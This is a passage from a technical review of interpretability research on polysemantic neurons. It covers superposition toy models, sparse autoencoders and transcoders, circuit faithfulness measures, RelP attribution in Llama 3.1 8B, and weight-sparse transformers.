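|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 0.05 | 0.0039 | 0.0475 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Overlapping reduces the error by a factor of 12 when concepts are active 5 per cent of the time, but more than doubles it when they are active half the time. At 5 per cent, including the third concept is no longer worthwhile if its errors count less than about 6 per cent as much as those of each other concept, because the interference then adds more weighted error than including the concept removes.

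Elhage and colleagues mapped how networks represent two concepts when only one dimension is available, training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. The second concept was either missing, in superposition with the first, or alone in the dimension, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version without biases exactly and found that some of the changes between outcomes are gradual. He also found that when both concepts are important and often present, the network may give them almost the same direction and so confuse them.

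### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis and others (2022), whose work Shi and colleagues review, treat the dimensions as a budget that training divides among the concepts. They define the capacity that concept i receives as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The sum runs over all concepts, including i itself. A concept at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each concept has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

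In this version of the toy model, the most important concepts each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between get a fraction of one. Fractions appear only if a concept's kurtosis is higher than that of a normal distribution. A concept that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1 meets this condition when it is present less than a third of the time. This explains more precisely why sparsity favours sharing, but the exact threshold comes from one simplified model with independent concepts.

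Real concepts are not independent, and this affects which ones share a neuron. When Elhage and colleagues made two concepts unlikely to occur together, networks tended to give them opposing directions. Concepts that usually occurred together got directions at right angles when there was room and similar directions when there was less. With very little room, the network stored only their combination. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives a related result, that the units of sparse autoencoders become polysemantic when concepts frequently occur together.

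Superposition therefore predicts that many concepts sharing a neuron will seem unrelated, since related concepts tend to appear in the same texts. Some neurons in image classifiers fit this prediction. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite work by Dreyer and others on a neuron that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, which rarely appear in the same photograph.

### From directions to neurons

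The basic toy model shows that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, but it doesn't show what individual neurons do. Its hidden layer is linear, so the axes have no special status. If we rotate the triangle by 90 degrees, w₁ becomes (0, 1), w₂ becomes (−0.87, −0.5) and w₃ becomes (0.87, −0.5). The first coordinate, which used to respond to all three concepts, now responds only to concepts 2 and 3, yet the network's outputs are exactly the same. This makes the model a better analogy for the residual stream than for the hidden layer of an MLP block.

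To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). The ReLU turns w₃ into (0, 0), so the triangle arrangement loses the third concept. They then trained networks with ten concepts and five neurons. When the concepts were dense, each neuron in the best of 1,000 trained networks represented a single concept. As the concepts became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both single-concept and polysemantic neurons.

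The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this version. A network that only has to copy its input doesn't need a hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. So the researchers also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each input, which requires a nonlinearity. One way to do this uses two neurons per concept, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Forty neurons could then handle 20 concepts. A network with 40 neurons, trained on 100 sparse concepts, represented more than 40 of them, so superposition can support computation as well as storage.

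Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one concept and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main concept, while its weaker ones have mixed causes. Someone reading only the top examples would think the neuron was monosemantic, a mistake people have made with real neurons. But the neurons for the most important concepts tended to be monosemantic.

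One arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found shows how misleading a single neuron can be. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for concept A and −0.5 for concept B, and output weights of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. If A is 1, the neuron activates at 2, adding 1 to the output for A, which is correct, and 4 to the output for B, which is badly wrong. If B is −1, it activates at 0.5, adding 1 to the output for B, which is correct, and only 0.25 to the output for A. A second neuron corrects the large error by strongly suppressing the output for B whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. A researcher who examined only the first neuron would conclude that the network treats A as evidence for B.

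### Signs of superposition in trained models

Elhage and colleagues describe patterns in real networks that fit the toy models. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, and they suggest this is because later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. In language models, they found that neurons in the first MLP block are extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this block separates the different uses of a token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and that each use is rare.

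These explanations are plausible, but they place the rare concepts in the late layers of one kind of network and the early layers of the other, and the researchers had not measured rarity in either. They list how to estimate the sparsity and importance of real concepts as an open question. Without such estimates, the theory can fit almost any distribution of polysemantic neurons across layers.

Compound words provide more direct evidence. Probing experiments by Gurnee and colleagues showed that several neurons in an early layer may each respond to "social security" and many unrelated phrases, while the sum of their activations picks out "social security" almost perfectly. A network has to detect that two words occur together to recognise a compound, and there are far more possible pairs of words than neurons.

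Hänni and others (2024) showed mathematically how a layer can detect many pairs of inputs with few neurons. In their construction, which Shi and colleagues describe, each ReLU neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are present. Suppose three neurons are all connected to "social" and "security" but differ in their other inputs. "Social security" activates all three. Another pair might activate one of them but is unlikely to activate them all. Each neuron alone responds to a variety of pairs, much like the neurons Gurnee and colleagues found.

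However, Hänni and others also proved that suitable random networks, with no training, contain enough information to read off every pair. A probe that finds "social security" in a group of neurons therefore doesn't prove that training built a detector for it, or that later layers use one. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would test whether training matters, and disabling the neurons and checking what the model predicts after "social security" would test whether later layers use them.

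Another kind of evidence comes from trying to prevent neurons from sharing. In an earlier 2022 experiment, Elhage and others at Anthropic trained language models with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax runs over all the neurons in the layer, so strongly activated neurons suppress the others. In a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's output is about 3.8. An input vector of the same length spread evenly over the neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), gives an output of 0.5 for each. The function thus penalises concepts that are spread over many neurons.

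More neurons became readable in the SoLU models, but other concepts apparently became harder to find. SoLU weakens a concept spread over many neurons without removing it, so later layers may still be able to use it even though a researcher cannot find it in any single neuron. One would expect this if the model had more concepts than neurons. A higher share of readable neurons therefore does not prove that a researcher can read more of what the model represents.

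### Whether training finds shared computation

A theoretical construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Recent experiments reviewed by Shi and colleagues tested whether it does. Braun and others (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. But Bhagat and others (2026) showed that the way the network embedded its inputs had changed the task, so that the task also rewarded mixing the inputs linearly. When they removed the mixing, the network's advantage disappeared.

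Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks on the task without the mixing and varied the penalty for errors. With squared errors, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest, but with errors raised to the fourth power, it handled all of them approximately. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activation pattern onto another input's neurons, the strongest output changed accordingly in every pair they tested.

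The penalty matters because an error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5 when squared, but as much as sixteen when raised to the fourth power. The higher power therefore favours many small errors over a few large ones, and sharing neurons produces many small errors. Language models aren't trained with either penalty, because their loss depends on the probability they give to the correct next token. These experiments show that training can produce heavily polysemantic neurons that compute something useful, but they can't show how common such neurons are in a language model.

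### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, and each concept affects at least one neuron, then at least one neuron must respond to several concepts. But a neuron can also respond to several concepts when the layer has as many neurons as concepts. For example, in a layer with two neurons and two concepts, concept A might produce activations of (1, 0) and concept B might produce (1, 1), so the first neuron responds to both. Later layers can still recover both concepts perfectly, even when they occur together, by using the second activation for B and the first activation minus the second for A.

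Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that neurons are polysemantic because the coordinates of a linear system can be chosen freely, and a different choice can spread a concept from one coordinate over several. They think it was a mistake to assume that positions in a model's vectors mean anything, though they accept that activation functions somewhat concentrate meaning in individual neurons. Their argument is strong for the residual stream but weaker for ReLU neurons. ReLU activations are never negative, and two directions without negative entries can be at right angles only if they have no neuron in common. Rotating separate concepts therefore can't alone explain why a ReLU neuron responds to two of them.

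Concepts can also end up sharing a neuron by accident during training. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and others (2024) studied networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Because the starting weights are random, each concept initially affects some neurons more than others. If training also favours sparse activations, or if there is noise in the network, two concepts can settle on the same neuron. Lecomte and others call this incidental polysemanticity. They analysed it in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

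Concepts could easily share a neuron by chance, even with ten neurons for every concept. Suppose each of 100 concepts is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of concepts, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five shared pairs, or two or three with 2,000 neurons. Accidental sharing becomes rarer in wider layers, as superposition would, so a fall in polysemanticity with width does not distinguish between them. A better test is to keep the width the same and change the starting weights or the pressure towards sparse activations.

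Some results suggest that incidental polysemanticity is avoidable. In a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger describe initialising and training toy networks, which had enough neurons to avoid sharing altogether, in a way that made the neurons monosemantic. They concluded that, at least in some limiting cases, monosemanticity may have no downside. Kong and others (2026), also covered in Shi's survey, split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. On logical tasks this reduced measured polysemanticity and raised accuracy, most of all where neurons had carried many concepts. The gain in accuracy suggests that sharing neurons had caused errors.

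Mixing may also be useful. Neuroscientists call neurons that respond to combinations of variables "mixed selectivity" neurons. A later layer that receives only A and B can't compute "exactly one of A and B" with a weighted sum, but it can if another neuron responds to both together, since A + B − 2 × (A and B) gives the answer. According to Shi and colleagues, Rigotti and others (2013) found that this kind of mixing lets a linear readout make more distinctions. Such a neuron would respond to an odd combination because the combination is useful, and giving each variable its own neuron would remove that benefit.

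### "Unrelated" according to whom?

All these explanations assume that a neuron's concepts really are separate, but people judge whether they are. Another neuron in the study by Dreyer and others responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Most people would see three concepts, though someone might group the clocks and locks as round dials with numbers. The model could have a single category that includes all three and has no name in English.

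Elhage and colleagues call a concept a feature, and preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, but they saw problems with the two others they considered. If a feature were any function of the input, "cat or car" would count as much as "cat". If it were any property that people understand, the definition would leave out properties that nobody has recognised yet, such as an unknown chemical structure that a network might use to predict how proteins fold.

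Their preferred definition removes human judgement, but it can give surprising results. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that a larger model might replace a single neuron for words in capitals with several more specific ones. The smaller model's neuron would then count as polysemantic, even though "words in capitals" is an ordinary concept. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on how large a model one considers.

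One can instead ask whether the model distinguishes the supposed concepts. A neuron whose activation never changes sign always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whether a clock or a lock activated it. If later layers respond the same way in both cases, the model treats clocks and locks as one category, regardless of how people label them. If other neurons correct the output in one case but not the other, as in the absolute-value network, the model distinguishes the two. An intervention can therefore test whether concepts are "unrelated" in the network's computation.

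The objection is strongest against neurons that researchers know only from a list of excerpts, and weaker against the compound-word neurons. Superposition already explains why "prime factors" and "International Coven" activate the same neuron, and why the network needs several neurons together to tell such phrases apart. To offer a competing explanation, someone who thinks the neuron detects a single strange category would have to use that category to predict which other phrases activate it.

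### Measuring polysemanticity

Attempts to measure polysemanticity have the same problem. Haider and colleagues count a unit as polysemantic if it is among the 30 per cent with the strongest activations for more than one class in a dataset. In GPT-2, the top units for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60 per cent, whereas two random sets of that size would overlap by 30 per cent. But a unit that responded to any discussion of films would rank high for both classes. The overlap may therefore reflect what the classes have in common rather than units that encode unrelated concepts.

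*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another confound. "Bank" can refer to money or to a river, so a neuron that is active in both contexts may be responding to the word rather than to two unrelated concepts. This is a serious possibility because earlier research had found that a model's vectors for words in context group by word before they group by meaning. The paper proposes a metric for the effect in individual MLP neurons and separates neurons whose activity depends on a word's sense from those whose activity does not. Telling the two apart requires comparing texts that share a word but not its meaning with texts that share a meaning but not the word.

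*NeuronScope* reports about twice as many meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B as in Gemma-2-2B. This is also hard to connect with the theory. Llama has more neurons, so if both models stored the same concepts, each Llama neuron could have fewer meanings. Llama may store more concepts, or GPT-4o may have divided the texts more finely. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many concepts each model represents.

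Even that number may not be well defined. The toy models assume that each concept has a single direction, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) identifies as perhaps the most fundamental difference from its own approach. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. If a model represents a quantity such as length along a curve, a neuron might respond to two separate stretches of it. The texts that activate the neuron would then seem to contain two unrelated sets of values, even though it helps represent only one quantity.

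Superposition remains the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, and the compound words are good evidence that something like it occurs in language models. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotated coordinates or accidents of training.

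## Neurons compared with learned features

If a model represents concepts along directions that involve several neurons, as superposition predicts, researchers can look for those directions instead of reading individual neurons. From 2023, much of the field did this with sparse autoencoders. Two 2026 studies compared learned features with neurons again, under conditions fairer to neurons, and found that neurons did better than in earlier comparisons.

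### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has one entry for each learned feature and usually has many more entries than x. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. Some versions instead keep the K largest entries and set the rest to zero.

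Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. Concept 1 produces activations of (1, 0), concept 2 produces (0, 1) and concept 3 produces (0.7, 0.7), so each neuron responds to two concepts. An SAE that has learned these three directions can write (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of the first plus 0.7 of the second, which adds up to 1.4, or as 1 of the third. The penalty is therefore lower when the SAE uses the third feature alone, so that feature becomes a detector for concept 3.

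The idea comes from neuroscience and signal processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces it partly to Olshausen and Field, who decomposed natural images this way in the 1990s and found that the resulting patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Older methods searched separately for the best f for every input, which would take too long for a language model. An SAE calculates f in one step.

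### The evidence that displaced neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and others at Anthropic trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 learned features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

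One of the researchers then rated samples of neurons and features without knowing which was which. The rubric gave up to 14 points, depending on how confident the rater was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the activating text and the tokens the neuron or feature promoted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis, and the median feature scored 12. The samples covered the whole range of activations, so the features' advantage did not depend on their top examples. Features also did better than neurons when Anthropic's model Claude wrote the descriptions and predicted activations from them.

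This is strong evidence about that layer, but its 512 neurons were the only MLP neurons in the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. A larger model also represents more concepts, so we can't infer how large the gap is elsewhere from one layer of a tiny model.

Cunningham and others (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scored units from small Pythia models for interpretability with OpenAI's description-and-simulation procedure. Learned features scored higher than the model's own coordinates, random directions and directions found by two standard statistical methods. But their main comparison used the residual stream, so it is weak evidence about MLP neurons.

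According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Paulo and others (2025) later found that learned features scored as more interpretable than MLP neurons on standard automated tests, and that transcoders scored higher than SAEs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that researchers wanted transcoders as well as SAEs because an SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder learns how an MLP block turns its input into its output.

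### Objections to sparse autoencoders

The reconstructed vector x̂ never matches x exactly, and nobody has a description for the difference. Leaving this error out of an account of the model's behaviour may omit something important, but including it leaves part of the account unexplained. In 2024 Gurnee reported that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did.

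Reducing reconstruction error does not necessarily make the features easier to interpret. A penalty on the sum of the entries favors smaller entries, even when the same features remain active. Rajamanoharan and others (2024) changed the design to avoid this and got better reconstructions. But Shi and colleagues note that people who rated the features without knowing which design produced them found features from both designs about equally interpretable.

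Another objection is that the penalty affects how information is divided among features. A larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones, so the features it finds depend partly on its size. Chanin and others also describe "absorption", in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose one feature detects words that start with S and another detects the word "short". Both would normally be active at "short". If the direction for "short" also includes the information that the word starts with S, only the specific feature needs to be active, which reduces the penalty. The general feature then stays inactive at "short", so describing it as "words that start with S" would be wrong about that word, with no visible reason for the exception.

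*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the same activations can also have several equally sparse descriptions. In the two-neuron example, activations of (1.7, 0.7) could be 1 of the first direction plus 1 of the third, or 1.7 of the first plus 0.7 of the second. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so an SAE that limits only the number of active features favors neither. This ambiguity may be one reason Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn mostly different features.

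SAEs also did poorly against simple alternatives in 2025. Kantamneni and others found that they did not outperform logistic regression on 113 classification tasks, and Wu and others found that simple baselines outperformed them at steering. Methods such as logistic regression learn from labelled examples, whereas an SAE has to find its features without labels. These results therefore count against using SAEs for concepts a researcher can already name, but leave open whether SAEs help to discover new ones.

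Testing an SAE directly requires knowing the correct features in advance. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) came close to this in *Sparse Transformer* by training a small model on children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks had 8,192 neurons but allowed only eight to be active at a time, so every block output was a sum of eight known vectors. The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, and looked for the learned direction closest to each neuron's output vector.

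The average cosine similarity was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. In a space of 256 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions would score roughly 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but recovered few of the vectors accurately. Yet its reconstruction error was only 3.8 per cent. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the units the model computes with.

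### Measuring circuits on verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with learned features by measuring how many of each are needed to explain a behaviour. Their paper, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses an existing test of subject-verb agreement. Each item is an incomplete sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural. For each of the test's four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 new pairs to evaluate it.

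The measured behaviour, m, is the score the model gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, M∖C the model without the circuit, and ∅ the model with every unit under study ablated. The two measures are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The researchers calculated m(C) by mean-ablating every unit outside the circuit, and m(M∖C) by mean-ablating the units inside it. A good circuit should have a faithfulness close to 1, because it can produce the behaviour by itself, and a completeness close to 0, because little of the behaviour remains without it.

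Suppose the difference in scores is 4.5 in the whole model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.1, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9. If the rest of the model gives 0.9, the completeness is 0.4 / 4, or 0.1. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete when other parts of the model can do the same task, which raises the second score.

Arora and colleagues first chose units with integrated gradients, the method also used to compute attribution scores for knowledge neurons. The resulting circuits of hidden activations, described at the start, were about a hundredth the size of circuits made of the MLP block's output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

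### Why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs

Earlier circuit studies used those output coordinates as their "neurons", which led them to conclude that neurons were a poor basis. Suppose a behaviour depends on one hidden neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, that neuron's output vector has 4,096 entries, most of them nonzero, so a circuit made of output coordinates needs a large share of them to preserve the neuron's contribution. An SAE trained on the same output can learn the vector's direction as a single feature, and a circuit made of SAE features then needs only that one. The comparison therefore favours the SAE, because its directions are fitted to the data and the output coordinates have no special relation to it.

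The attribution scores show the same difference. Hidden activations had more extreme scores than output coordinates, so a few high-ranking units could account for more of the behaviour. The highest-scoring hidden activations were also spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

### Assigning credit with RelP

The remaining gap between neurons and SAE features came from the attribution method. Integrated gradients requires several backward passes through the network (ten in this study), and its estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP. They developed this method at the same time as Jafari and others (2025) and adopted Jafari and others' name for it.

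RelP runs the model normally on a sentence, then treats three quantities as constants when it calculates the gradients: the attention weights, the scale used in normalisation, and the logistic factor inside the Swish function. Most of the model is now linear for that sentence. A unit's score is

score = (v − v′) × slope

where v and v′ are its activations on the original sentence and on the paired one, and the slope gives the effect of a small change in v on m in the simplified model. One backward pass produces all the scores.

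Gated neurons need a correction because they still multiply two quantities. The neuron from the beginning has a gate sum of 3 and another sum of 2. Its logistic factor is about 0.95, so its activation is 0.95 × 3 × 2, or 5.7. Multiplying each sum by its own slope gives 5.7 for the gate and 5.7 for the other sum. The total is 11.4, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the slopes at every such multiplication, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer.

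With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each position in a sentence) gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits became as small as circuits of SAE features. The researchers used the simplified model only to choose the neurons and evaluated every circuit in the original model. Hidden activations also needed much smaller circuits than output coordinates when the method used only the original sentences, without their paired versions. In two Gemma 2 models, hidden activations again needed circuits about 100 times smaller than output coordinates did, and they performed similarly to SAE features.

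### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues then repeated a study by Lindsey and others (2025) at Anthropic on how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and others had used transcoders to trace these steps in one of Anthropic's own models. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

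They kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257. From these they chose 23 by hand because their descriptions, which came from Transluce's database, seemed particularly meaningful. They sorted the 23 into six groups that matched Anthropic's categories, then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4:

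| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or in several languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Text about capitals | Yes |
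| Say Austin | 3 | One responds to words ending in "un" | Yes |

The changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but that of a different state.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079-, had a large effect by itself. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model take the second step, because the change was specific and held across many questions.

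The case for the other neurons is weaker. The 23 are 9 per cent of those the method found, and the researchers picked them for their descriptions, so they show that some neurons in the circuit are readable without showing what most of them do. Some labels also fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a reader who didn't know the question would be unlikely to connect words ending in "un" with Austin. The steering results for each group come from a single multiplier, which the researchers selected from a wide range.

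The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand, each from a different layer, because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. They judged that we can learn nothing specific about a task from neurons that are always active. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to find what distinguishes one task from another, but the model may still need those neurons to answer.

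All of these tasks use short sentences built from templates, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even here a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections between neurons are harder still to interpret, because the researchers needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of 80 per cent on verb agreement.

### Why a small circuit does not show that neurons have one meaning

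A circuit's size depends on how many neurons matter for one task, so even a small circuit can contain neurons that have other meanings elsewhere. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects and to chess openings. The agreement test contains no chess, so the neuron would track plural subjects perfectly there. Researchers could include it in a very small circuit with excellent faithfulness and completeness and never learn about its response to chess.

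The same study may include a real example of a neuron with two roles. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. Neuron L21/N10677- contributed an average of 2.4 per cent of the score when the answer ended in 1, and almost nothing otherwise. But its description concerns the word "and" before lists. Either the neuron has both roles or the description is wrong, and the circuit does not show which.

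L28/N10436-, by contrast, may have a single role, promoting "7" as the next digit, which its description obscures. It contributes when the sum ends in 7, while its description is about years in texts on US presidents. The example years in the description end in 7, and the active token is the part before the 7. Circuits can help to resolve an apparently polysemantic neuron, but only if someone compares its role in several tasks.

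*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested the meaning of neurons separately from circuit size. It treated each neuron's positive and negative activations in Gemma 3 4B as two units and measured how easily the texts that activated each unit could be told apart from other texts. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the sample covered the full range. A neuron's weaker activations also formed several coherent clusters, so neurons can form small circuits and still be polysemantic.

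### Networks trained to have readable neurons

Another response to polysemantic neurons is to train a model that has fewer of them. The children's-story model was trained with a limit on how many neurons could be active for this reason. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of the story model's neurons and used the descriptions to decide which of 20 new texts activated each one. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for neurons from an ordinary model of the same width and 50 per cent for guessing.

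Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

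The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head uses the first to find the mark and copies the information from the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. (A node can be a neuron or a single channel of an attention head or of the residual stream.)

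A circuit for closing lists led to a successful prediction. The model finds the depth of nested brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When the researchers gave the complete model long nested lists, it closed them with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than circuit size because the researchers predicted an error that nobody had used to find the circuit.

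Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the weights sparser without enlarging the model makes it worse at predicting text, and the researchers have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also report that some concepts remain spread over several nodes that serve other functions too, especially in the more complex tasks. In preliminary experiments, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translations between the two at each layer, so that changing a readable unit in the sparse model could steer the ordinary one.

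### Doubts about pruned circuits

A February 2026 replication, using models trained on simple stories, supported the claim about size but cast doubt on whether the circuits show what the model really does. Weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and these circuits looked interpretable. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit needed about 30 nodes to exceed 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". There was no reason for the original model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

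Pruning also changed what individual nodes responded to. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned one, and another detected questions only after pruning. Interpreting these nodes only within the pruned circuit would have given a wrong description of what they do in the full model.

The clearest failure was on sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search used only sentences whose two names differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name or by predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it cannot have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that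 gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in same-gender sentences.

These experiments fixed the unused nodes at zero, while OpenAI had fixed them at their averages (mean ablation). Zeroing produced smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. The replication therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, and its criticism concerns the search method, not the training of sparse models. OpenAI's researchers had already warned that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

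The neuron circuits in Llama carry some of the same risk, because they also rely on mean ablation and on sentences from a few templates. RelP ranks neurons by their estimated effect in the full model, whereas OpenAI's search adjusts the choice of nodes until the circuit performs well, so RelP should be less likely to identify a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Researchers could check for this by running RelP on a nonsense task, or by testing whether an agreement circuit still works on sentences that don't fit the template.

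### Which unit to try first

Many researchers still think neurons are the wrong unit. Korznikov and colleagues assume that ordinary neurons are polysemantic and hard to interpret. When they trained an ordinary MLP block to imitate their sparse one, each of its neurons combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also found concepts that neurons do not isolate. The researchers looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest activation fell on the right phrase 76 per cent of the time, and the best neuron's almost never did. Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons for the Russian word for "red", and transcoder features that combined several neurons gave a cleaner unit.

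Arora and colleagues take the other view, that researchers should learn all they can from neurons before turning to learned features. Neurons come with the model, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. SAEs also rest on unverified assumptions about how concepts are arranged. Arora and colleagues ask that every new method of this kind at least include a comparison with hidden activations.

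The same transcoder study supports this. When the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. The transcoders reconstructed each block's output better, which suggests that some of what they capture has little effect on the model's predictions. Their features were also unstable across training runs. In one layer, a transcoder with a million features shared only about 22,000 with a second one trained from a different starting point, and nearly half of those shared features closely matched a neuron.

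Whether neurons or learned features are the better unit of analysis depends on the task. Neurons are a sensible starting point for finding which parts of a model produced a particular answer, because they form circuits as small as those of SAE features and their activations are exactly what the model computes. Learned features are more likely to include a unit for a specific phrase or rare concept, though a researcher would still have to show that the model uses that unit.

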